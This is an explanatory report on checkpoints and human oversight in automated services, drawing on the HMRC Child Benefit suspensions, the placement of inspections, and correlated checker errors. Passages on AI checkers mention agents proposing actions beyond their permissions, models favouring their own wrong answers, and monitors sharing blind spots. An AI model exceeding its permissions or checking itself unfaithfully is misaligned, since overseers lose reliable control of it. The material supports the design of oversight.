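# Checkpoints and human oversight in automated services, and whether they stop failures from recurring

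## What is a checkpoint in an automated service?

A checkpoint is a point in a service where a person or a program can inspect the work and then change, stop or reverse it. A clerk who reads a benefit decision before it goes out works at a checkpoint, as does a radiologist who corrects a report drafted by software. A checkpoint can also be automatic, such as a program that refuses any payment above a set limit. Software now decides benefit claims, answers customers, sorts medical scans and drives passengers, and lawmakers rely on checkpoints to keep people in control of it. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), overseers under the Act must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret outputs, override or reverse them, and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without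 enough checking.

A service system consists of the software, staff, rules and customers that together deliver a service, so the software is only one part that can go wrong. Researchers call such a system socio-technical because its results depend on all of these parts. The idea goes back to Trist and Bamforth in 1951. In *Socio-Technical Theory* (2023), Abbas and Michael explain that the practical advice is to optimise the social and technical sides jointly.

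### A failure that took both software and staff

In 2025 HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, stopped Child Benefit payments to thousands of people who were entitled to them. The benefit is broadly for UK residents, and HMRC wanted to find claimants who had moved abroad without reporting it. The Home Office, the interior ministry, matched claimants against airline passenger data and gave HMRC the names of those who seemed to have been abroad for 12 weeks or more. The fullest account is *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog.

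Both departments knew that travel data could not establish where someone lived. The data included people who booked a flight and then cancelled, and missed the return of anyone who flew out and came home by ferry, through the Channel Tunnel or across the Irish land border. In a 2024 pilot, experienced compliance staff therefore checked the payroll tax records for each person first. If the person still had a job in the UK, staff dropped the case and went on paying. This check removed 527 of the 4,183 matches they investigated, or 13%.

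When the full rollout began in August 2025, the experienced staff HMRC had planned to use were not yet available. HMRC brought in temporary staff, judged the payroll check too complicated for them, and moved it to the end of the process. A government answer in the UK Parliament (2025) described the omission as a way to "streamline the process". By October, HMRC had suspended 23,794 payments. As of April 2026, it had confirmed 38% of those claimants as ineligible and cleared 59% (14,156 people), with the remaining cases still open.

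Neither the unreliable matches nor the temporary staff would have caused this failure alone. Travel data with the same gaps did less damage in the pilot, where experienced staff screened the matches. The temporary staff would have had little to get wrong if the matches had been reliable.

But the missing check explains only part of the problem. When HMRC ran a simplified payroll check that autumn, it cleared 5,327 of the 14,156 people, a little over a third. That share is rough because the simplified check favoured claimants. Most of the others would probably have lost their payments even with the check in place, and the pilot had suspended 1,411 people who turned out to be eligible. Those suspensions resulted from a different design choice, which was to stop payments first and ask for evidence afterwards.

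### The five parts of a checkpoint

Five things define a checkpoint: what triggers it, who or what inspects, what they can see, what they may change, and what happens if nobody responds. Two checkpoints with the same name can differ greatly in these. The following comparison describes HMRC's request for evidence of residency before and after the changes that the National Audit Office describes.

| Part | First rollout, from August 2025 | Second rollout, from March 2026 |
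|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A match in the flight data | A match in flight, ferry or rail data, with no sign of a UK job in the payroll records |
| Who inspects | Temporary staff | HMRC staff, with a separate team checking all their work at first |
| What they can see | The claimant's answers to as many as 73 questions, plus documents | Answers to 15 questions, plus fewer documents; a longer form follows for some |
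| What they may change | Restore the payment or end it | Continue, suspend or end the payment |
| If the claimant does not respond | The payment has already stopped, and ends after a month | The payment runs for a month, then stops, and ends after a further month |

The first four parts overlap with a template that Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) set out in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. The template covers which signals reach the overseers, who the overseers are, what authority they hold and how they can intervene. The group tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. In the hiring case, they found a risk that two overseers would each leave the job to the other.

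A checkpoint depends as much on what the inspector can see as on who the inspector is. HMRC told the auditors that staff, not software, made each suspension, following guidance. But once the payroll check was gone, those staff relied more on a travel record known to be incomplete.

The fifth part, what the service does when the reviewer doesn't respond, is easy for designers to forget and can make the other four ineffective. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) describes two neighbouring levels on an influential scale of automation. At one level, the computer acts only if a person approves. At the next, it acts unless the person objects within a limited time. The two screens may look almost identical, but if the reviewer is at lunch, the first service does nothing and the second goes ahead. Neither default is safe in every case, since a claim that waits indefinitely for approval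 leaves a family without money.

### In, on and over the loop

Writers on automation usually describe the human's role in relation to a loop, and "human in the loop" has several meanings. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* traces it to three fields. In aviation the human must prevent unintended harm, in autonomous weapons the human authorises consequential actions, and in machine learning the human supplies feedback that trains the model. A more exact description is useful because someone who labels training data may never see a live case.

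A person in the loop approves each case. Baum and Laux compare this person to a gate: without their act, no decision comes out.

A person on the loop watches a service that runs by itself. Like a switch, the person can intervene to redirect it.

A person over the loop sets the rules and reviews the totals, such as how many payments the service stopped this week and how many it later restored. Names for this position vary. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) uses a European Union term from 2019, "human in command", for the people who hold ultimate authority over a system. Gaube and colleagues use "systemic oversight" to mean watching results across many cases and then retraining or redesigning the system. Baum and Laux both propose rule-setting and periodic review under the name "on the loop", but note that neither practice can change an individual decision once the service has made it.

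One person can hold all three positions at once, as in Baum and Laux's example of a partly automated car. The driver confirms each lane change (in the loop), can overrule the car's choice of route (on the loop), and can adjust how readily the emergency brake reacts (over the loop). Emergency braking happens too fast for anyone to usefully intervene, so the driver can control it only by adjusting the brake beforehand.

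The Child Benefit case is a good reason not to rank "in the loop" above the other positions. HMRC had a person in the loop for every suspension but nobody effective over the loop. Its internal auditors found no single senior owner and no forum responsible for approving the move from pilot to routine use, and staff had dropped the early payroll check at a workshop in May 2025. The period covered by the travel search had grown from 12 months to five years, which HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun. Managers tracked ineligible claims and losses prevented but did not directly measure what happened to claimants. A rise in phone calls alerted them around mid-October, but the week beginning 20 October was still the busiest of the rollout, with 5,240 new enquiries.

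Baum and Laux therefore do not count someone as an overseer if they must click "approve" on every case and do so without real judgement. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) go further and argue that the loop metaphor itself is misleading. They accept that it fits some settings, but argue that in most of today's deployed decision systems it implies safety that does not exist, much as "greenwashing" makes a polluter look environmentally responsible. Their criticism is fair when an organisation offers only the label, but weaker once it states which position a person holds and fills in the five parts.

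### A benefit-renewal service

A hypothetical public agency can illustrate the arithmetic of checkpoints. Each month, it renews a benefit for 10,000 people in five automated steps. All figures about the agency are invented.

| Step | A typical error | Cases per month in which an error starts here |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read documents | The software misreads a payslip | 200 |
| 2. Match records | It links the claimant to a stranger's tax record | 100 |
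| 3. Decide eligibility | It applies a rule that does not fit the household | 100 |
| 4. Calculate the amount | It leaves out a child | 50 |
| 5. Pay or suspend | It stops the wrong person's payment | 50 |

That makes 500 wrong cases a month, or 5%, assuming no case has two separate errors. An early error carries through to later steps. If step 1 reads a monthly wage of £310 as £3,100, steps 2 to 5 can all work as designed and the service will still cut off someone with very little money.

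Up to step 4, all of this happens inside the agency's own records, where a correction takes a few minutes and the claimant need not hear about it. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, strictly separate prediction, recommendation, decision and execution, and in this service the agency still has time to correct a mistake between deciding (step 3) and executing (step 5). Step 5 is when the decision affects the claimant. A wrongly suspended payment is a nuisance that back pay can put right for someone with savings, but for someone who lives on the payment it is an irreversible step, one whose effects nobody can fully undo, because the arrears do not cancel a missed rent payment or the weeks of worry. HMRC backdated the payments it restored automatically, but it had finished only 76% of the eligible claimants' enquiries by mid-November 2025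 and 93% by the end of December.

### Catching one error and preventing the next

Suppose the invented agency adds a team of reviewers, people who inspect cases at a checkpoint. They look at all 10,000 cases after step 5 has drawn up its instruction to pay or suspend, but before the instruction takes effect. They stop 825 cases, of which 350 are wrong and 475 are correct. The other 150 wrong cases go through. Those 150 are misses, errors that a checkpoint lets through, and the 475 are false alarms, correct cases that a checkpoint stops or flags.

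The reviewers missed 30% of the errors and stopped only 5% of the correct cases, but more than half of the cases they stopped were correct, because correct cases outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as signal detection, in which an overseer gathers cues until the evidence seems strong enough to act on. A reviewer who acts on weaker evidence will miss fewer errors but stop more correct cases.

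A checkpoint's false alarms can do as much harm as the cases it misses. HMRC's travel-data exercise was a checkpoint meant to catch payments that should have ended, and 14,156 of its 23,794 stops were false alarms.

An incident is a recorded event in which a service caused harm or nearly did. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* uses a narrower definition, in which an "AI incident" requires actual harm and an event that could plausibly lead to harm is an "AI hazard". The wider definition is more useful for studying checkpoints, because a wrongful suspension that a reviewer stops exposes the same fault in the service as one that goes through.

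After an incident, an organisation can easily fix a fault and believe it has also removed the cause. A glossary from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines a correction as removing the fault someone has found, and a corrective action as removing its cause. The 2015 edition of the quality-management standard ISO 9000, quoted in ANSI's *Corrective Action vs. Preventive Action*, likewise defines corrective action in part as "action to eliminate the cause of a nonconformity".

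In the invented service, changing £3,100 back to £310 is a correction, while repairing the document reader so that it stops adding a zero to wages is a corrective action. Reviewers who catch and fix 350 errors in a month have made 350 corrections, but the reader will still misread another 200 documents the next month. A checkpoint can work this way for years without the service improving.

HMRC made a correction when it restored 5,327 payments after the simplified payroll check. It also took corrective actions, or at least attempted them, by putting a payroll check back at the start of the process, adding ferry and rail data, and giving people a month to answer before any suspension.

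Whether they worked depends on whether the failure recurs, meaning that another incident of the same kind happens after a corrective action. The answer depends on how broadly "the same kind" is defined. HMRC no longer pursues Northern Ireland claimants who travel to Ireland, so this exercise should not cause another Northern Ireland resident to lose the benefit after a trip to Ireland. It could still cause an eligible person to lose the benefit because of a travel record, which is a recurrence under a broader definition. Any count of recurrences also has to be compared with the exposure, meaning the number of cases in which the failure could have occurred. HMRC restarted with 50 new enquiries a week and increased to 100 in the second half of April 2026. At 100 a week, it would take a year to open as many as it opened in the week of 20 October 2025.

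## What kinds of checkpoints can be built in?

A checkpoint can apply before the service acts, while it is working, after it has decided, or to the service as a whole. The table below describes twelve kinds as the invented benefit agency might build them into its 10,000 monthly renewals. Every entry in the last column is a design choice, and another agency could reasonably choose differently.

| Checkpoint | Trigger | Who inspects, and what they can see | What they may change | If nobody responds |
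|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan review | A new batch or procedure | A manager; the planned steps and record searches | Edit or reject the plan | The batch does not start |
| Approval | A proposed suspension | A caseworker; payslip, tax record, household details | Allow or refuse it | The payment continues |
| Validity check | Every payslip | A program; this month's wage and last month's | Hold the case | The case waits |
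| Monitor with alarm | Daily suspensions pass a limit | A duty officer; counts for each step | Investigate or pause a step | The alarm goes to a manager |
| Escalation | Two income records disagree | A caseworker; both records | Decide the case | The old payment continues |
| Pause and takeover | Staff notice something odd | The officer running the batch; the live queue | Work cases by hand | The software resumes at a set hour and notifies staff |
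| Delayed execution | A decision to suspend | The claimant and a caseworker; the decision and reasons | Withdraw the decision | It takes effect after 30 days |
| Audit sample | A random tenth of finished cases | An auditor; the whole file | Correct those cases, report the error rate | Errors stand and nobody knows the rate |
| Reversal | Someone reports an error | A caseworker; the decision and payment history | Restore the payment with arrears | The error stands |
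| Stopping the service | Signs of a shared fault | The service's owner; totals and example cases | Halt all renewals | Suspensions halt after two hours |
| Rollback | Errors rise after an update | An engineer; results from both versions | Restore the old version | The new version stays |
| Restriction | Errors cluster in one group | The service's owner; error rates by group | Send that group to caseworkers | The software keeps the group |

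### Before the action

A plan review takes place before the software handles any cases. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents that operate ordinary software such as browsers and file systems, recommends that people see an agent's intended workflow before it does anything of consequence. This is a good way to catch errors of scope. When HMRC's travel search grew from 12 months to five years, a manager reading a one-page plan had a better chance of noticing than a clerk looking at one claimant's flights. But a manager can't tell from a plan whether the software will misread a payslip.

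An approval checkpoint holds an action until a person allows it. In *Agent-Native Applications*, Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026) describe software that pauses, shows the proposed action and its context, records the person's decision and resumes accordingly. They know of no commonly adopted standard for this exchange, so each builder decides what the reviewer sees.

Approval is slow, so it is most worthwhile before a step that can't be undone. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends that more than one person independently check decisions such as a withdrawal of funds, with a documented way to settle disagreements. Even two reviewers will miss an error that their screen doesn't show. If step 2 has linked the claimant to a stranger's tax record, and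 both reviewers see only that record, the suspension will look justified to both. An approval can also go out of date, for example if a caseworker approves a suspension on Tuesday and a payslip showing that the suspension is wrong arrives on Thursday, before the software acts.

An automatic validity check compares a value with a rule. For example, a rule that holds back any wage ten times last month's would catch the £310 that the software misread as £3,100, but it would miss £310 misread as £370. Luo and Leon-Garcia give such a check four possible results: it can let the action through, block it, let it through with some content removed or changed, or send it to a person.

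They also built a prototype in which AI agents worked on research, emergency response and supply chains. In 75 runs, they deliberately showed each agent tools it had no permission to use. The agents proposed 187 actions outside their permissions, and the prototype's automatic checks refused all of them. The result is encouraging for fixed rules about permissions, but the runs didn't test human approval, because a script approved everything that should have gone to a human reviewer. Checks on single actions also miss harmful sequences. As Luo and Leon-Garcia point out, reading a database may be acceptable, but reading it and then messaging an outsider may be a leak.

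### While the service is working

A monitor measures the service as it runs and raises an alarm when a number crosses a limit. It works well for sudden changes, such as a jump in suspensions after someone loads a faulty file, but it is poor at finding a fault that has been there from the start. The invented agency's software misreads 200 payslips every month, so that number looks normal.

An alarm also has to leave time to act. In March 2018 a self-driving test car run by Uber killed a pedestrian. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the timing from the crash investigators' report. The car first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact and predicted a collision 1.5 seconds before, but it warned the driver only 0.2 seconds before, which is roughly how long a person takes to react.

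Escalation means passing a case from the automated system to a person. It suits cases that the designers knew the software could not settle. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) gives the example of a welfare claim in which income records conflict with the declared income, or in which the claimant has no documents to prove hardship. The EDPS warns that software may register high uncertainty and still carry on unless someone has built a mechanism for handing over the case. Designers often assume that the handover will happen automatically. Even with such a mechanism, escalation based on uncertainty will miss a payslip that the software misreads with high confidence. A person or program outside the original process can help. In Luo and Leon-Garcia's design, a review can start from a rule fixed in advance, from an agent's own request, or from a coordinating program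 that detects a pattern across many steps, such as mounting costs.

With pause and takeover, a person suspends the automation and does the work by hand for a while. This is useful when something unexpected happens, such as a large employer sending corrected payslips halfway through a batch. It depends on somebody noticing the problem, and it is impractical for large volumes. At 15 minutes a case, one month's renewals would take 2,500 hours by hand.

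### After the decision

Delayed execution leaves time between a decision and its effect. Chen and colleagues favour it for AI agents, in the form of drafts, dry runs and a recycle bin in place of permanent deletion. The month of continued payment in HMRC's second rollout is another example. A delay helps if someone who knows the facts hears of the decision in time. It does little for a claimant who never opens the letter, and people are unlikely to object to an overpayment. The delay also means the agency pays an extra month of benefit to everyone whose suspension was correct.

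An audit sample is a random selection of finished cases that auditors check to estimate how many errors got through. The EDPS suggests a fixed sampling rate, such as 10%, and wants the sample to include both favourable and unfavourable decisions. An audit that covered only decisions to suspend payments would miss people the agency was paying by mistake.

Of the 9,175 cases that the invented agency's reviewers let through, 150 are wrong. A 10% sample would contain about 15 wrong cases, which the auditors would multiply by ten to estimate the total. Because the sample is random, that estimate would fall between about 80 and 220 in most months, even if the auditors recognised every error in the sample. Rare failures are even harder to detect, because if a fault affects only five of the 9,175 cases, there is a 59% chance that the sample contains none of them.

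Reversal restores what the service took away. It suits a wrongful suspension that the claimant was able to wait out, but it begins only when someone reports the error, often through a complaint.

### Stopping, rolling back or restricting the service

Some faults affect too many cases to correct one by one. If an update makes the document reader add a zero to every wage, the agency needs to stop the whole service. Staff may hesitate to do that when they only suspect a fault, so the EDPS recommends a formal "stop-the-line" authority that they can use without fear of reprisal. Stopping the service is a crude remedy for a fault that affects five people a month, because it delays everyone else's renewal. It also depends on somebody noticing that the cases share a cause.

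Rolling back to the earlier version is less drastic, and it suits faults that an update introduced. It cannot help if the old version had the same fault, or if something outside the service has changed, such as the layout of a payroll company's payslips. It also does not correct decisions the new version has already made.

An operator can restrict a service to the cases where it works. In a radiology example from Gaube and colleagues, a hospital committee limits an AI tool to certain patient groups. Similarly, if the benefit agency's software kept misjudging irregular incomes, the agency could send self-employed claimants to caseworkers. Restriction requires the agency to identify who is affected, so it wouldn't help if the software misread payslips at random across all claimants.

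Even combined, these checkpoints do not make a bad service acceptable. The EDPS argues that a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm has a deficient design and should not go into production until the risks have been dealt with.

### Interventions that end by themselves

Most of these checkpoints let a person either stop a process or allow it to continue. In *Intervention User Interfaces*, Schmidt and Herrmann (2017) proposed a way to design for the options in between. They define an intervention as an action a user takes to divert an automated system from its predefined behaviour while it is running. An intervention interface keeps the user aware of the process without demanding constant attention, suggests what the user could change, and applies the change immediately.

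Parking a car illustrates the difference. A driver parking by hand checks and corrects the car's movement every 100 to 500 milliseconds. With a parking assistant, the driver only picks a space and starts the manoeuvre. The driver might intervene by briefly returning to finer control, for example to avoid tree roots, and then let the assistant continue.

Under Schmidt and Herrmann's six design principles, users should be able to predict the automation, see their options, explore the effects safely, reverse both the system's actions and their own, spend little attention on routine operation, and know who is in control. Limiting how long an intervention lasts matters as much as any of these. Some truck drivers turn off an automatic braking system when it reacts to cars joining the motorway, then forget to turn it back on, and Schmidt and Herrmann report that this regularly causes accidents.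 Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, suggests a button that suspends the system for a preset time and signals when the system is active again.

Herrmann also extends the idea from moving machines to decisions about cases, and sorts interventions into six levels by how much mental effort they take. The benefit examples here are invented.

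| Level | What the person does | In the benefit agency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rejects a decision until new information or a deadline arrives | Holds a suspension until an employer replies |
| 2 | Rejects or changes the decision in this case | Keeps the usual amount despite a proposed cut |
| 3 | Changes data, thresholds or rules for this case | Corrects the wage to £310 and runs the decision again |
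| 4 | Changes parameters or rules to explore the effect | Tests whether averaging three months' wages alters the result |
| 5 | Changes parameters or rules for certain future cases | Accepts older payslips for six weeks from staff of a bankrupt firm |
| 6 | Influences several linked cases, with an eye to side effects | Holds the claims of two people whose incomes affect each other |

A level 5 intervention closely resembles a change to the system itself, which Herrmann calls reconfiguration, except that the intervention expires. In a public agency, an expiry may not be enough, because two claimants with the same facts could get different answers a week apart. Herrmann wants managers to decide who may intervene and under which conditions, and such rules matter most at the higher levels.

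Interventions can also expose a fault worth fixing permanently. Herrmann wants staff to record each intervention and the reason for it, so that frequent, similar interventions lead to a reconfiguration. But the evidence for the whole approach is thin. Herrmann derived the levels from a theory of how people plan actions, without experiments of his own, and knows of no complete intervention interface that anyone could test.

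### Errors that show only in totals

Even a careful reviewer can miss a serious fault when inspecting one case at a time. Gaube and colleagues therefore divide oversight into at least three layers. People in the real-time layer correct or halt individual outputs before they do harm. People in the systemic layer work "over the loop", reviewing results across many cases. People in the compliance layer enforce legal and contractual duties. For example, a hospital's compliance officer might use patient reports to demand that a model be retrained.

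In one hiring example, software transcribes recorded job interviews and scores each applicant from 0 to 100. Poor audio leads to worse transcripts, especially for people whose first language is not English, which can lower an applicant's score. A hiring manager checks individual applicants, using a tool that warns of transcription errors and bad sound. A technician tracks the scores of different groups over time, and a compliance officer judges whether a reported problem concerns fairness.

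Suppose, with invented figures, that the fault lowers non-native speakers' scores by four points on average, and that scores within each group have a standard deviation of 15 points. A manager who sees a score of 58 that should have been 62 has no reason to doubt it. But with 400 applicants in each group, chance would typically produce a gap of only about one point between the averages (15 × √(2/400) ≈ 1.06), and the technician would see a gap of about four. The groups might differ in other ways, so that gap alone would not prove the software unfair, but rescoring a few dozen interviews from corrected transcripts would help to settle the question.

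The technician can then warn the others or stop the scoring software, while the manager can only set aside a score and judge the applicant independently. Reports therefore have to go both ways between the layers, because totals hide errors too. If the benefit agency's software reads 100 wages too high and 100 too low by similar amounts, the average wage barely changes, but 200 people have the wrong figure on file.

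### How much the person can change

Chiodo and colleagues classify set-ups by how much the person's answers can change the result. They borrow the oracle machine from computability theory, the study of what programs can compute. An oracle machine is a program that can pause, ask an outside source a question and continue with the answer. Here the source is a person. A question counts as real only if different answers leave different sets of possible outputs, and the power to halt the process does not count.

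In *trivial monitoring*, the person answers no real questions. A benefit reviewer, for example, can only let a decision through or stop it. In an *endpoint action*, the person answers exactly one real question and that answer is the output, as when a caseworker chooses between paying, reducing and suspending a benefit. In an *involved interaction*, the person answers more than one real question, possibly with no fixed limit. The caseworker might confirm the wage, then the matched tax record, then the household's circumstances, while the software recalculates after each answer.

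Chiodo and colleagues depart from the usual talk of loops by calling a person who can only accept or reject one proposed result a trivial monitor, however carefully that person judges. The label makes the role sound less important than it can be in a benefit service, where the claimant may need someone to stop a wrongful suspension. Chiodo and colleagues accept that the power to halt can be crucial for safety.

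They recommend involved interaction where possible, because each question reveals something about how the software reaches its result. Answering 20 yes-or-no questions is mathematically equivalent to picking one item from a list of 1,048,576, but only the questions are practical for a person. Their argument is theoretical, and they acknowledge that many questions can tire people and let biases build up. Involved interaction also weakens accountability, because the more often the person and the software exchange answers, the harder it is to tell whose contribution caused a failure.

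Trivial monitoring makes it easy to name someone to blame, but blaming that person is often unfair. Chiodo and colleagues use the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame and so protects a faulty system. They report that in the Uber case, criminal and civil liability fell on the driver and the company escaped it. The driver could have braked at any time and was looking down for most of the last six seconds before the crash. But Uber had asked the driver to hover over the controls without touching them, and the driver had not needed to intervene for 19 minutes.

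The EDPS gives a clearer example of oversight without power. In 2020 Ofqual, England's exams regulator, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but it had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

Chiodo and colleagues would hold the person wholly responsible only for proven malice or serious negligence, and even then they would expect the designers to have built in safeguards. For failures with causes that are hard to separate, they cite British asbestos cases in which nobody could prove which employer's fibres had caused a worker's cancer. The courts made each employer liable in proportion to its share of the exposure.

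## At which steps of a process should checkpoints go?

HMRC had to choose whether to run its payroll check at the start or the end of the process. Manufacturers face the same kind of decision, because any stage of a production line can ruin an item and they have to choose which stages to follow with an inspection. If they inspect only at the end, they waste work on items that an early stage has already ruined, but inspecting after every stage may cost more than the waste it prevents.

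In *Allocation of Screening Inspection Effort*, Lindsay and Bishop (1964) solved the problem with dynamic programming, which builds the answer to a large problem from the answers to smaller ones. They also showed that under the cheapest plan, the factory always inspects either every item or none at each possible point. Each inspection costs the same and, as long as the items look alike, saves the same on average, so if it pays to inspect one item, it pays to inspect them all. When some cases are visibly riskier than others, an organisation can do better by checking only the riskier ones.

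Trippi (1968), in *A Computer-Based Model for Inspection Planning*, modeled a production line with 48 identical stages. Each stage ruined 2% of items and gave another 5% a repairable defect. For a batch of 1,000 items, defects and inspections together cost $19,386 with no inspection, $4,548 with one inspection at the end, and $3,580 with four, which was the cheapest plan. Ten inspections cost only about 4% more than four, and moving them by a stage or two made almost no difference.

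That tolerance depended on the stages being alike. When Trippi made each stage more expensive than the one before, the cheapest plan had 18 inspections, spaced closer together towards the end of the line. The cheapest plan with only three inspections cost almost twice as much.

### A worked example

Suppose the invented agency runs a second benefit through the same five steps, with different error rates. Step 1 (reading documents) has errors in 1% of cases, step 2 (matching records) in 3%, and steps 3 and 4 (eligibility and amount) in 1% each. No case has more than one error, and step 5, which pays or suspends the benefit, adds no errors. A check costs £3 and, for now, we assume it finds every error made up to that point. Repair costs £20 for each step staff redo. If step 2 picks the wrong tax record and a check finds this after step 4, staff must redo steps 2, 3 and 4, which costs £60. An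 error that reaches step 5 costs £2,000.

With no checks, 6% of cases reach step 5 with an error, which costs £120 per case on average. One check after step 4 reduces the total to £6.20, made up of £3 for the check and an average of £3.20 for repairs. A second check after step 2 halves the average repair cost to £1.60 but costs another £3, so the total rises to £7.60.

The answer changes if repairs are expensive, for example because staff have to contact employers again.

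| Checks after | Cost per case, repairs at £20 a step | Cost per case, repairs at £200 a step |
|---|---|---|
| No step | £120.00 | £120 |
| Step 4 | £6.20 | £35 |
| Steps 2 and 4 | £7.60 | £22 |
| Steps 1, 2 and 4 | £10.40 | £23 |
| Every step from 1 to 4 | £13.20 | £24 |

If repairs cost £200 a step, two checks are the cheapest plan, and the best place for the extra one is straight after step 2, the step that fails most often. The same two checks are cheapest at any repair cost between £37.50 and £300 a step, so the agency needs only a rough estimate of that cost to choose well.

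Four possible positions allow only 16 plans, few enough to compare by hand. Thirty positions allow more than a billion. Dynamic programming gets round this by asking, for each step, where the previous check should have been. Let F(j) be the lowest cost per case of everything up to and including a check after step j, with F(0) = 0. Then:

F(j) = min over i < j of [F(i) + C(i,j)]

Here C(i,j) is the cost of a check after step j plus the expected repair of errors made since the check after step i. (If i is 0, there was no earlier check.) With repairs at £200 a step, C(2,4) is £3 for the check, £4 for errors from step 3 (1% × two steps × £200) and £2 for errors from step 4, or £9 in all. The whole calculation takes four lines:

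| Check after step | Total for each possible previous check | F(j) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None: 0 + 5 = 5 | £5 |
| 2 | None: 0 + 13 = 13; step 1: 5 + 9 = 14 | £13 |
| 3 | None: 0 + 23 = 23; step 1: 5 + 17 = 22; step 2: 13 + 5 = 18 | £18 |
| 4 | None: 0 + 35 = 35; step 1: 5 + 27 = 32; step 2: 13 + 9 = 22; step 3: 18 + 5 = 23 | £22 |

Working backwards, the agency can see that the £22 is based on a previous check after step 2, and that the £13 for that check is based on having none before it. The agency could also make its last check after step 3 and accept the errors from step 4, but those errors alone would cost £20 a case, bringing the total to £38.

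For 30 steps, this method needs 465 values of C instead of a billion comparisons. *Shortest Route Models for the Allocation of Inspection Effort* (White, 1969) treats the same problem as a search for the shortest route through a network, where each link runs from one check to the next and its length is the cost. This version can also limit the number of inspectors. For lines too complicated to search completely, *Allocation of quality control stations in multistage manufacturing systems* (Shetwan, Vitanov and Tjahjono, 2011) reports that a simple search rule found acceptable plans much faster than trying every plan.

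Checks also affect how long everyone waits. Penn and Raviv (2004), in *Optimizing the Quality Control Station Configuration*, give the example of four machines that run close to capacity and each ruin 5% of items. An inspection after the first machine almost halves the average time an item spends on the line, because ruined items no longer queue for the other three. A benefit office might see a similar effect if it returned incomplete applications on the first day, although an understaffed checkpoint creates its own queue.

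### When checks miss errors

Real inspectors make mistakes, but 32 of the 58 inspection models classified in *A survey of inspection strategy and sensor distribution studies* (Mandroli, Shrivastava and Ding, 2006) assumed that they never do. When a check can miss errors, some cases carry an old error past it. The calculation for placing checkpoints therefore has to include how likely a case is to be wrong already, as well as where the last check was.

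Eppen and Hurst (1974), in *Optimal Location of Inspection Stations in a Multistage Production Process*, showed that dynamic programming still works. At each stage, the best policy is usually to inspect in one range of conditions and carry on in another, though they found exceptions. Ballou and Pazer (1982), in *The Impact of Inspector Fallibility on the Inspection Policy*, found that under some conditions the inspectors' average error rate strongly affected how many checks to use and where to put them. Variation around that average hardly mattered. A manager therefore needs a good estimate of the average catch rate, and can worry less about how much it varies from day to day.

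Suppose the agency's single check after step 4 catches only 70% of errors, and repairs again cost £20 a step. Out of 10,000 cases, 600 have an error and 180 of these reach step 5. The cost per case rises from £6.20 to £41.24, nearly all of it from those 180. A second check after step 4 that also catches 70% may help a great deal or not at all, depending on whether it misses the same errors as the first.

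| Second check | Errors reaching step 5, per 10,000 cases | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| None | 180 | £41.24 |
| Misses exactly the same errors as the first | 180 | £44.24 |
| Its misses have a correlation of 0.25 with the first's | 86 | £25.84 |
| Its misses are unrelated to the first's | 54 | £19.71 |

The second check pays for itself if it catches about 9% of the errors that the first one missed. This threshold is low because an error costs £2,000 and a check costs £3.

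The correlation of 0.25 comes from *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), which measured it in language models that judged the same claims. A more pessimistic paper on AI code review, *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), warns that two checkers with the same blind spots together miss almost as much as either one alone. Different models seem to do better. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared three leading models as checkers and found that their errors overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks.

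A model is a poor checker of its own work. In tests on questions about medical images, *Verification Mirage* (2026) found that models were more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had produced it themselves, even when they weren't told where the answer came from. Using a separate checker may not be enough. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) points out that if one AI agent misreads a specification, and a second agent reads the resulting code before writing tests for it, the tests can confirm the misreading. In the benefit agency, a second reviewer should start from the payslip rather than the first reviewer's notes.

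The agency also has to measure the 70% on mistakes that the system actually makes. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) argues for testing automatic checkers this way, since a checker can be excellent on random errors and still miss the ones the system makes.

The best positions can also change when checks miss errors. If the checks' misses are unrelated and repairs cost £20 a step, putting two checks after step 4 costs less (£19.71) than putting one after step 2 and one after step 4 (£26.87), because errors from steps 3 and 4 then go through both checks. At £200 a step, checks after steps 2 and 4 cost less again, at £41.86 against £45.92. Each added check can also stop correct cases. If each check wrongly stops 5% of the correct cases it sees, then in 10,000 cases one check stops 470 correct ones, and two unrelated checks stop about 917.

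### Checking an AI agent partway through a task

Someone who gives a long task to an AI agent has much the same problem as the factory, except that the main loss is the person's own time. For *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) first watched eight people supervise agents on five tasks each, such as planning a trip or turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Most followed the same pattern. They checked the final result, and if it was wrong, they went through the agent's steps from the beginning until they found the first mistake. They then told the agent what to change and waited while it redid everything from that step on. Seven of the eight disliked being able to check only at the end.

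The group turned this pattern into a recursive formula that uses seconds instead of pounds. For each stretch between two checks, the model includes the time needed to confirm the result. For each step where the first mistake could have happened, it adds the time to diagnose, correct and redo the work, weighted by the probability of a mistake there. Unlike in the agency example, the agent can go wrong again after a correction, so the calculation restarts from the last correct step.

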